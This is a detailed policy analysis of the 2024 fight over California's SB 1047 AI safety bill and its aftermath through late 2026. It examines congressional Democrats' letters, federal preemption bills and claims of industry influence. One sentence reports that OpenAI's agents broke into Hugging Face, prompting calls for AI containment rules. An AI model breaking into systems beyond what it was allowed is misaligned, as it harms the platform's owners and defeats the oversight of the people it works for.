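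Lofgren and Eshoo set out their credentials more fully on 19 August. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinated federal research on AI. They credited the act with leading to NIST's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Since 2019, the Science Committee had held fifteen hearings with a major focus on the risks of AI. Lofgren and Eshoo had also consulted the committee's Democratic staff, mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts, and said their conclusion rested "in no small part" on that advice.

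The Democrats singled out an October 2023 hearing at which, they said, testimony had contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They cited the testimony of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of claims about what AI can do. But a committee does not endorse testimony by hearing it, and Bender spoke four months before Wiener introduced the bill.

Their experience was most relevant to the claim that nobody yet knew how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The Science Committee deals with research, measurement and technical standards. It has no special knowledge of negligence law or of where companies choose to incorporate, and the 2020 act imposed no safety duties on AI developers. Lofgren also made a mistake within her committee's expertise when she wrote that the bill required companies to follow NIST's guidance. The staff's agreement is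 weaker support than it seems, because they worked for the committee's Democrats, whom Lofgren led.

Committee expertise best explains Lofgren's part in the intervention, and it explains Eshoo's fairly well. It cannot directly explain why Khanna or Correa signed, since neither sat on the Science Committee. They may have deferred to Lofgren, as members of Congress often do with a colleague who knows a subject better.

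### When a state should defer

Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have realized that it would look odd for California Democrats to tell their own state to leave a subject to the federal government. They wrote that they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's forward-looking laws from preemption, citing its privacy laws and its exemptions under the federal Clean Air Act. But they said that state legislatures should defer to "federal legislative efforts" where the federal interest was "substantial", as they believed it was for the subjects SB 1047 covered.

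The congressional Democrats cited the United States' lead over China. They also argued that because AI's reach is international, the federal government would have to negotiate any rules with other countries.

A usable rule would have to distinguish AI from privacy and clean air, and this one does not do it well. Personal data crosses borders at least as easily as an AI model does, and the federal government has had to negotiate with the European Union over data transfers. Carmakers sell nationwide, and greenhouse gases from California's cars affect the whole world. Congress recognized the federal interest in car emissions by barring states from setting their own standards, but it let California set its own with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency.

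Deferring to federal legislative efforts fits the members' own history even less well. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 53 to 2. The bill would have overridden most of California's privacy law. Eshoo and Barragán cast the two votes against it, after the committee rejected Eshoo's amendment to let states go further than the federal standard. Peters and Cárdenas, who also sat on the committee, did not vote against it. Pelosi, then Speaker, said in September that the bill did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their own law, and the House never voted on it.

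Congress was therefore much closer to passing a national privacy law in 2022 than a frontier AI law in August 2024. Eshoo, Barragán and Pelosi still did not ask California to defer. They defended California's privacy law because they thought the federal bill was weaker. That is a good reason, but it makes the choice between state and federal rules depend on which rules are better. In that case, the federalism argument adds little to the members' objections to SB 1047's contents.

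One difference between the two cases helps the members. In 2022 Congress was proposing to override a law that California already had, while in 2024 the members were advising the state not to pass a new one. Someone can oppose federal preemption and still think that a state should sometimes choose not to legislate.

They could also have put more weight on national security. Federal agencies have classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons that they cannot share with a California board, and they have laboratories and cleared staff who can test whether a model gives out dangerous information. Ten days after Lofgren and Eshoo wrote, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine new models before release, and California had nothing comparable.

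This is a good argument for federal testing, but SB 1047 would not have prevented it. Federal agencies set safety standards for cars, and people injured by a badly designed car can still sue the maker under state law. Similarly, California could have held developers responsible for carelessness while federal scientists tested for the dangers they understood best.

### What Congress had done so far

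Wiener had answered much of this argument on 11 August, before Lofgren and Eshoo made it at length. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that, apart from the law banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". It had not passed laws on data privacy, the harms of social media or net neutrality, and California had legislated on all three. Gandhi, less politely, found it surprising that members "mired in gridlock" over federal AI rules would try to obstruct a state's.

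Wiener exaggerated slightly. In 2018 Congress removed some of websites' legal immunity in sex trafficking cases, and in 2022 it approved about $50 billion for the chip industry in an act that the Science Committee helped write. But the 2022 act mostly handed out money, and Wiener was talking about laws that protect the public from what technology companies do, where he had a strong case.

California would have lost little by deferring to Congress if Congress had been about to act. Some efforts were under way, including an AI accountability bill by John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, which a Senate committee approved during that Congress. But Lofgren and Eshoo did not name a bill that California should wait for, and as members of the House minority they could not have brought one to a vote.

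Congress would have lost nothing if California had gone first, because it could have overridden SB 1047 at any time. The burden would have fallen mainly on developers, who might have had to comply with a state law and then switch to a different federal one. The members could have replied that temporary state laws tend to become permanent when Congress is slow, and that a California law on frontier AI is in practice a national one. Both points are true, but Congress could address either by legislating.

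### After the veto

On the day of the veto, the House Science Committee Democrats quoted Lofgren as saying that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance". The administration's main measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold that SB 1047 used. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after the veto.

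In its December 2024 report, the bipartisan House AI task force described preemption as one tool Congress could use and recommended studying existing rules on AI.

In the October letter that MacKenzie described, Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a more definite request, urging the members to pass protections for whistleblowers. Brad Carson, the group's president and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, made the request because restrictive nondisclosure agreements were keeping AI companies' staff from telling federal officials about risks.

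In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill to protect these whistleblowers. None of the nine wrote the bill, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored in the House.

By then Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress. Both had announced in late 2023 that they would retire, and they left in January 2025, so Eshoo knew when she asked California to defer to Congress that she would not serve in the next one. Pelosi announced in November 2025 that she would not run again and will leave in January 2027.

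In 2025 the argument over state laws changed because Republicans tried to block them without replacing them with federal rules. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Every Democrat voted no, including the seven of the nine who were still in the House. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reported that House Republican leaders were considering preemption again that November, this time in the annual defense bill. Congress passed that bill without it.

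The seven members' votes are weak evidence of their views on AI, since the budget bill also cut taxes and Medicaid and Democrats would have opposed it anyway. The votes were also consistent with the members' opposition to SB 1047, because they had asked only one state to drop one bill, while the moratorium would have stopped all states from enforcing most of their AI laws for a decade. In the short term, however, both the request and the moratorium would have left frontier safety without a state or federal law.

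### The draft law of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the kind of law Lofgren and Eshoo had wanted California to wait for. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks explaining how they judged and managed catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in property damage. Companies that broke the safety rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

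Representative Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would also have protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation. In exchange for these federal rules, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people used the models.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards. The draft would also have overridden California's law on disclosing training data and part of its watermarking law, SB 942, one of the bills Wiener had listed for Lofgren in 2024.

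Of the nine, only Peters was among the six House members who released the draft. He called it "an encouraging first step" in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Peters also helped introduce the revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and welcomed uniform standards in place of "a fifty-state patchwork" in Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar argument in August 2024, and Peters's position is consistent with his record on the 2022 privacy bill.

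Other Democrats rejected the draft on the day it came out. The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Lieu later said the commission spoke only for itself and not for the party's leaders, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had named Lofgren an ex officio co-chair when he set up the commission in December 2025. That role formally puts her on the opposite side from Peters, though the statement does not show her own view of preemption.

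Outside Congress, the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the preemption clause. Carson called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. He had asked the members in 2024 to pass whistleblower protections, and the draft that Peters supported contained them, but he did not think they justified preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

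The draft also bears on whether California should have waited. Obernolte and Trahan presented a single national standard as a remedy for a patchwork of state laws, which could not exist until states had legislated. Three states had already enacted part of what they proposed to make federal law. If those states had followed Lofgren and Eshoo's advice to California, Congress would have had fewer laws to copy and less reason to hurry. But state laws were not the only pressure on Congress. Bullock traced a sharp change in the AI policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

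The July bill would have overridden less state law, barring states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Capitol Releases quoted Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, who welcomed the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

Under that wording, California could not have required developers to publish their safety protocols, hire auditors or report incidents. But neither the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk nor the shutdown requirement obviously belongs to any of the three areas. A court might have read the clause more broadly, but on a plain reading, the bill Peters introduced would have blocked some parts of SB 1047 that the members liked and allowed the parts they had most wanted to stop.

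### Congress at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act made little progress in its first months. In late August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who helped introduce the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

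By mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax". Democrats had not agreed on a plan either. Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, while Lieu was promoting a different bill, written with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Lofgren had objected even to the milder version in SB 1047, which gave no official such a power.

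Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September, exactly two years after Newsom's veto, AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord with Trump on frontier model safety.

Congress had done somewhat better on the present harms that Lofgren wanted legislators to deal with first. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026).

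By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety or one overriding the states' AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override the state laws as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. The laws written specifically for frontier safety were all state laws, including California's SB 53.

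Although Lofgren and Eshoo could not have predicted in August 2024 who would win that November's elections, they knew that Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law most of its members said they wanted. That record would have given California good reason to expect a long wait for federal AI legislation.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Trahan has already changed her position on preemption. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Eshoo proposed much the same in her amendment to the 2022 privacy bill. If Congress adopted it for AI, California could pass a law as strict as SB 1047 without waiting for federal action.

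## Whether the letters repeated the AI industry's arguments

Critics thought the members were passing on what AI companies and their investors had told them, rather than acting on expertise or a concern for federalism.

### The charge

The day after eight members asked Newsom for a veto, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, wrote that their letter was full of "industry talking points repackaged under congressional letterhead". His piece, *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, appeared in his newsletter, Obsolete. Gandhi told the members that their arguments and inaccuracies clearly echoed those of industry opponents, but he left open whether they had done this on purpose. The harshest criticism came after the veto, when Transformer's editorial *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accused Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna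 and others of amplifying distortions from the campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, had led that campaign. The Chronicle's report in Government Technology also said that the members' arguments appeared to echo those of Meta and of Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder.

The serious version of the charge is that the letters repeated the industry's mistakes. Shared opinions would prove little, since many people with no stake in AI companies also disliked the bill. According to the charge, Lofgren misdescribed the bill in the same way its corporate opponents had days earlier. Seven colleagues then joined her in a letter that repeated a false statement after Wiener had replied to her, and the first three signatories had for years taken money from companies that wanted to stop the bill.

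Much of the evidence comes from Lovely, who wrote about the letters in five publications, so a fact that appears in several of them may not have been checked independently.

### The texts in date order

Most of the arguments in the members' letters were public well before any of the nine wrote. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, said it had raised concerns in May 2024 about the burden on open-source development and startups' access to models. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that in June Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. By mid-July, when Fortune (2024) described the fight over the bill, Gandhi admitted that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. Anyone who followed AI policy that summer,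 as the Science Committee's staff did for their jobs, would have come across these arguments.

Three texts from the days before Lofgren's letter to Wiener of 7 August allow a closer comparison. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. On 6 August Engine (2024), a nonprofit that advocates for startups, asked legislators to oppose the bill. Li (2024) argued against the bill in Fortune magazine the same day, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*.

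| Argument or claim | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Engine, 6 August | Li, 6 August | Members' documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must follow NIST guidance (false) | No | No | No | Lofgren, 7 August |
| The "kill switch" duty extends to models that others have downloaded (doubtful) | Yes | No | Yes | Lofgren, 7 August |
| The original developer is liable for other people's misuse | No | In part | Yes | Lofgren, 7 August |
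| Standard safety tests do not exist | Yes | In part | No | Lofgren, 7 August |
| Meta's decision on Europe shows that firms may withhold models | Yes | No | No | Lofgren, 7 August |
| The bill neglects present harms such as deepfakes | No | No | Yes | Lofgren, 7 August |
| The bill would hurt small businesses directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Khanna, 13 August |
| Company officers risk perjury charges | Yes | No | No | Not in Lofgren's letters |
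| The bill violates the US Constitution | Yes | No | No | Not in Lofgren's letters |
| Certifying outcomes could intrude on users' privacy | No | No | No | Eight members, 15 August |
| Physical controls are the way to stop AI-assisted weapons | No | No | No | Eight members, 15 August |

Lofgren's clearest mistake, the claim that the bill required companies to follow NIST's guidance, was apparently her own, since none of the three earlier texts contains it. Andreessen Horowitz had made a different and fair complaint, that auditors would lack standardized metrics and benchmarks. Lofgren's committee oversees NIST, so her staff would naturally have thought about its unfinished guidance.

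The letters could also have misstated someone else's argument. According to Lovely, TechNet, a trade group whose members included Google, Meta and OpenAI, wanted California to wait for national safety standards that were still being prepared. TechNet's argument is close to Lofgren's complaint but does not contain her error.

Gandhi's reply to the eight members shows that they repeated the NIST claim on 15 August. Wiener had already answered Lofgren by then, but in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* he mostly disputed her statement that the guidance did not exist. He never told her directly that the bill did not make the guidance binding. The repetition looks more like carelessness than a decision to ignore a correction.

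The shutdown claim is better evidence for the critics. Andreessen Horowitz argued from the wording of the July text that a developer had to be able to shut down a covered model, even one it did not control. Li then wrote that the bill required a way to shut a program down "at any time", and that people would hesitate to build on programs that might disappear. A day later Lofgren wrote that developers would have to be able to turn off their systems "at any time" and that no entrepreneur would build on them.

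Lofgren's wording and reasoning are closer to Li's than to those of the firm, which worried more about hackers exploiting the switch. But she did not cite Li, and a day is very little time to draft, footnote and approve a congressional letter. It is just as likely that both had heard the point from the same people.

The July text was ambiguous about control, so the Democrats could have misread it without hearing the argument from anyone else. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media, who liked the bill's focus on the largest models, also thought the shutdown provision seemed to assume that developers could control other people's derivatives.

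Lofgren's letter most closely matches Andreessen Horowitz's where they discuss companies abandoning California. The firm wrote that it was not "far-fetched" to fear that developers would leave the state or cut it off from their products, and gave Meta's and Apple's recent decisions on Europe as examples. Lofgren predicted that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models, added that this was "not entirely speculative", and gave Meta's decision as an example. Both cited the same article in The Verge, a technology news site. Both letters also make the argument in the same order, and this passage is the best textual evidence that someone in Lofgren's office had read the firm's letter or talked to people who had.

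The shared citation is still only moderate evidence. The article was less than three weeks old and was an obvious example for anyone making that argument. Lofgren's staff also probably did not paste the citation, because her footnote misspells the reporter's name and the firm had spelled it correctly.

The two letters made different claims about open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that practically anyone who modified a covered model, including startups, would fall under the law. Lofgren claimed that the original developer would be liable for what other people did with the model. A staff member working from the firm's letter would have been unlikely to arrive at Lofgren's claim, although one who had read Li's article might have.

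Lofgren also left out some of the industry's most effective arguments. Andreessen Horowitz had devoted a section to perjury, and Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, was falsely claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Lofgren mentioned neither. She also did not use Andreessen Horowitz's argument that the bill unlawfully burdened interstate commerce, although she sits on the Judiciary Committee. Her letter was three pages long, which explains some of the omissions, but a lobbyist writing on her behalf would probably have mentioned the risk of prison.

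Khanna's statement is closer to the industry's case. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted him as agreeing "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation while calling the bill ineffective. His complaint that the bill would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses matched Andreessen Horowitz's main theme and had the same weakness, since few small businesses could spend $100 million training a model. The firm at least tried to address this by arguing that early-stage AI companies "routinely" exceeded that amount, but its evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million from investors, not that they had spent that much on one model.

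OpenAI mainly objected to a state regulating AI. According to a New York Times report that Lovely cited, the company told Wiener that serious AI risks were matters of national security for the federal government. The report appeared on 14 August, five days before Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar argument to Rivas. Microsoft was officially neutral, but one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company also preferred a national law. However, Lofgren had already mentioned her committee's jurisdiction on 7 August, and members of Congress would probably favor a federal decision without any lobbying. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by Wiener's office in answer to OpenAI's own letter, came on 21 August, after the last of the members' letters. In it, Wiener remarked that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill.

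### Other places the arguments could have come from

The footnotes in Lofgren's letters suggest that she relied mainly on academic and government sources rather than industry ones. In the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, she drew on the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who worked at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, and on the Biden administration's July report on open-weight models. Her other two citations were The Verge and a Google research blog about the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which she used as an example of progress through open science.

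On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo added sources that few technology lobbyists would choose. They cited a paper on AI safety by Deborah Raji, a researcher known for exposing bias in commercial facial recognition, and Roel Dobbe. They also cited Bender, a critic of the industry, and a Nature article warning against leaving medical AI to big technology companies. To support the value of openness, they referred Rivas to a joint statement that Mozilla had published in October 2023, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

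Mozilla opposed the bill for some of the reasons Lofgren gave. It is a nonprofit, though most of its revenue comes from a search agreement with Google. Surman, its president, told Roll Call that he wanted AI regulation and that California could lead in it. Andreessen Horowitz did not talk about regulation in this way.

In the same week as Lofgren's letter, researchers from seven University of California campuses and students and postdoctoral researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California also published a statement against the bill. They called forecasts of AI risk unscientific and feared that companies would release fewer open models, according to CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, later said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain a significant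 burden for open-source developers even after the amendments. These academics may have had their own links to companies, but their objections show that someone could reach the members' position through academic work on AI.

The members also liked parts of the bill that companies disliked. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the whistleblower protections and public reporting. Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the audits and about confidential information becoming public. Anthropic had asked for weaker whistleblower protections, according to Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher whose analysis Lovely summarized in Obsolete. Lofgren also said the bill neglected deepfakes and discrimination, but the industry did not want laws on those either. Wiener told her that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other AI bills he had listed.

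To explain where their views came from, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risks with experts in universities, civil society and federal agencies, and with companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capital. This describes the broad consultation one would hope for, but it also confirms that investors had regular contact with the people who advised on the letters. The two members did not name anyone or say who had raised which point.

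The bill's supporters also often used the same language. Gandhi's open letter and Wiener's reply to Lofgren make several of the same points about Congress, the companies' voluntary promises and California's economy. Encode Justice's role as a sponsor was public, so nobody concluded that it had captured Wiener. But the members of Congress presented their views as the product of committee work, so it matters more who else contributed to them.

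### Andreessen Horowitz and the eight-member letter

Lovely reported in The Guardian that an Andreessen Horowitz partner was the first to publish the eight-member letter. If so, the firm had a copy before the public did. That would be consistent with a friendly congressional office giving the firm the letter to publicize, and perhaps with closer cooperation.

The fact that the partner had the letter does not show that the firm wrote it, asked for it or saw a draft. By the time the letter was public, Newsom's office and the offices of eight members of Congress had it, and Lofgren and Eshoo had shared it with Rivas. Any of these offices, or a lobbyist who had received it from one of them, could have passed it on. The firm had separately hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. Lovely did not say how the partner got the letter or how long he had it before publishing.

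Another reason for caution is that The American Prospect corrected an earlier article by Lovely, which had wrongly suggested that an Andreessen Horowitz partner had early access to a Chamber of Commerce poll. This does not mean that Lovely was wrong about the letter, and the order in which people posted it online is easier to check than who saw a poll. Transformer gave no evidence for its statement that Andreessen Horowitz "appears to have the ear of Lofgren."

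The firm was also connected to the letter through Li. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in World Labs, the AI company she founded, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the eight-member letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's article prominently without mentioning her company. Fortune's author note described Li only as a computer scientist.

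Readers of Li's article should have known about her company. It gave her an interest in the bill apart from any her investors had, since a company with that much money could conceivably train a covered model one day. But she is also a professor who had argued for years that universities need more computing power, and much of her article was about academic research. She answered the conflict-of-interest charge after the veto, when Newsom had chosen her to help draw up new rules. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), she said that if startup leaders and academics had a conflict of interest in policy discussions, so did the leaders of Big Tech, who had the most influence in those discussions. That is a reasonable argument for including her, but it does not explain why the article omitted her company.

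### How trade groups used the letters

It is much easier to document the industry repeating the members' arguments than the reverse, which critics alleged. Two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, CalChamber, a business lobby, ran an article with "Leading Calif. Democrat" in the headline. The article summarized her letter alongside Li's article and the academics' statement, and repeated her mistake about NIST's guidance.

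On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that it shared many of Lofgren's and Khanna's concerns. Eight organizations sent him a joint letter on 27 August, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). In the copy from NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, they quote the eight members of Congress at length to support their main argument, that California should punish misuse of AI and leave its development alone. The quoted passage is about users' privacy and does not appear in the Andreessen Horowitz letter, Engine's letter or Li's article. Engine had lobbied against the bill before any member wrote, and it was one of the eight organizations, so by then it was borrowing an argument from the members.

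The same week, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) described the joint letter as part of growing opposition that included California's congressional delegation and Pelosi. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, named the signatories on 29 August and wrongly called Pelosi the House minority leader, a post she left in 2019. A day later SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter from two more trade associations, linked to the eight-member letter. The associations listed the members' worries about startups, scientific development and protection from AI's potential harms in the same order as the end of Lofgren's first letter. They also wrote that the measurement of AI safety was still in its "infancy". Lofgren had used that word three weeks earlier, but it is too common to be strong evidence of borrowing.

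Trade groups quote whoever is useful to them, so none of this shows that they arranged the letters. But the letters were useful to them because a Democratic governor could dismiss a complaint from NetChoice or the Chamber of Commerce as self-interest more easily than the same complaint from the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee.

### The campaign contributions

On the day the Assembly passed the bill, Lovely reported in The American Prospect that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received $4.2 million from the technology industry over their careers. This is the best-known figure for their industry funding. He calculated it from each member's 20 largest career contributors, using data from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in American politics. Leading AI companies and AI investors gave more than $2.7 million, and software companies that belonged to trade groups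 opposing the bill gave another $1.5 million. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million.

Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates for Congress. The contributions OpenSecrets lists under Google come from the company's employees and from its political action committee, which collects money from employees. Lovely said that his totals included employees' donations, but he did not say how much came from employees and how much from the committees. Khanna has long refused money from political action committees, so his share must have come almost entirely from individuals.

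An engineer who gives Khanna $500 may care about abortion or the war in Gaza and have no view on AI liability. She may also have supported SB 1047. More than 110 current and former employees of the top five AI companies endorsed the bill, as Lovely himself reported in The Guardian. Counting employees' donations as industry money makes sense as a measure of how closely a politician's supporters are tied to an industry, but less sense as a measure of what Google's management paid for.

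The totals also cover many years. Eshoo entered the House in 1993, Lofgren in 1995 and Khanna in 2017, so by August 2024 they had served a combined total of nearly 70 years. The $4.2 million averages about $60,000 per member per year. Most of it probably came before anyone was lobbying about frontier AI, when the same companies cared about copyright, immigration, privacy and antitrust.

Lovely wrote that the money made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top contributors. Its share of all their donations would be lower. But his method leaves out technology companies below the top 20, so it could understate the industry's total.

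Even a perfect count of donations could not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them. A district with many technology workers will tend to elect someone who likes technology companies and will also produce a lot of technology donations. Money can also buy a meeting in which a sincere politician hears one side's account of a bill first and finds it convincing. Each of these cases would produce the same figures in the OpenSecrets database as a politician who did what her donors wanted.

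Lovely wrote that many of the other five signatories had taken a lot of money from technology companies, but he did not give totals for them or for the 31 California Democrats who stayed out. If many of those 31 had received as much as the signatories, the donations would explain little. Wiener's case also suggests that ties to the industry do not settle the matter, since he wrote the bill even though critics on the left had faulted him for being too cozy with the industry.

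### Lofgren, Khanna and their districts

Lofgren's daughter works on Google's legal team, which is a closer tie to the company than the donations Lofgren received. After reporters revealed this in 2021, a watchdog group asked Pelosi, then Speaker, to negotiate Lofgren's recusal from her roles in antitrust oversight. Eshoo and Khanna defended her, according to Lovely, and she kept the roles. Google opposed SB 1047, so Lofgren had a family connection to an interested party, but there is no evidence that her daughter was involved in the letters.

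Lofgren had often sided with the large technology companies before. In 2021 she voted in the Judiciary Committee against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the biggest platforms from favoring their own products. Lovely described her as a leading opponent of laws to regulate Big Tech. But she and Eshoo had also written a federal privacy bill, first introduced in 2019, that would have created a new agency to police how companies use personal data. Her record suggests that she distrusts rules on how technology companies design and sell their products but is readier to protect users' data. Her position on SB 1047 fits that record, which makes it less likely that she needed persuading in August 2024. The record does not show how she came to hold these views.

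Khanna's ties are mainly to his district, which includes the headquarters of Apple and Nvidia. Google's headquarters is in the district Eshoo represented. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A representative from San Jose or Santa Clara could worry about a law on AI companies for the same reason that one from Detroit worries about a law on cars.

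Voters probably did not share this worry. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 59 percent support for the bill among Californians in July and 65 percent in early August. In a California Chamber of Commerce poll from 9 to 12 August, 28 percent were in favor and 46 percent against. The Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state, but it did not mention the $100 million threshold. Even allowing for some bias in the institute's polls, the members seem to have spoken more for their districts' employers than for their voters.

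None of the three answered the critics point by point. Lofgren and Eshoo came closest to replying when they described their staff's consultations, but they wrote that passage before most of the criticism appeared. They also recalled that "some in Congress and in industry" had opposed them over California's privacy laws. On the day of the veto, Lofgren repeated her earlier reasons and did not mention donors.

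### The records that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the drafts of the letters, with their dates and the names of the people who edited them. Emails between the committee's staff and Andreessen Horowitz, Google or TechNet in July and early August would be nearly as good. But the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, does not apply to Congress. Unless a member releases these papers or someone leaks them, they may stay private for decades.

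A company could have asked members of Congress to oppose SB 1047 without disclosing it in federal or California lobbying reports. Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose their work on federal laws and policies, which probably does not include asking a congresswoman to write to a state senator about a state bill. California's rules cover attempts to influence state officials, not members of Congress such as Lofgren.

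Some of the missing facts could still be recovered. The Andreessen Horowitz partner could say who sent him the eight-member letter and when. Lofgren's office could release the staff memo that was supposed to accompany the letter to Rivas, and say when her staff first wrote the passages on the shutdown requirement and on companies leaving California. If her staff wrote those passages before 2 August, they could not have taken them from the firm's letter. If the passages first appeared in a draft after a call with the firm, Lovely would have been largely right about them.

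## Pelosi's statement and the contest for her House seat

Nancy Pelosi's role in the intervention is harder to explain than Lofgren's. She sat on no committee in 2024, so she had no official responsibility for AI, and she did not sign the letter to Newsom. Reporters also suggested a motive that only she could have had, because Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and her daughter Christine might want it too.

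### How she built the statement

Most of Pelosi's statement of 16 August reported other people's views. She began with President Biden's and Congress's work on AI, including the House task force led by Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. She then gave "the view of many of us in Congress" that SB 1047 was "well-intentioned but ill informed", and cited Lofgren's letter to Wiener and the previous day's letter to Newsom in support. The copy of the statement on Longterm Wiki links to both letters. Gandhi told the nine members that Pelosi's statement reiterated many of the letter's points.

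Pelosi's phrase "many of us" overstated the public opposition to the bill in Congress. Of the 535 voting members, only Pelosi and eight others had publicly opposed it. Lieu, whose task force she had just praised, was not one of them. She may have known of colleagues who objected in private, but she named only Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna.

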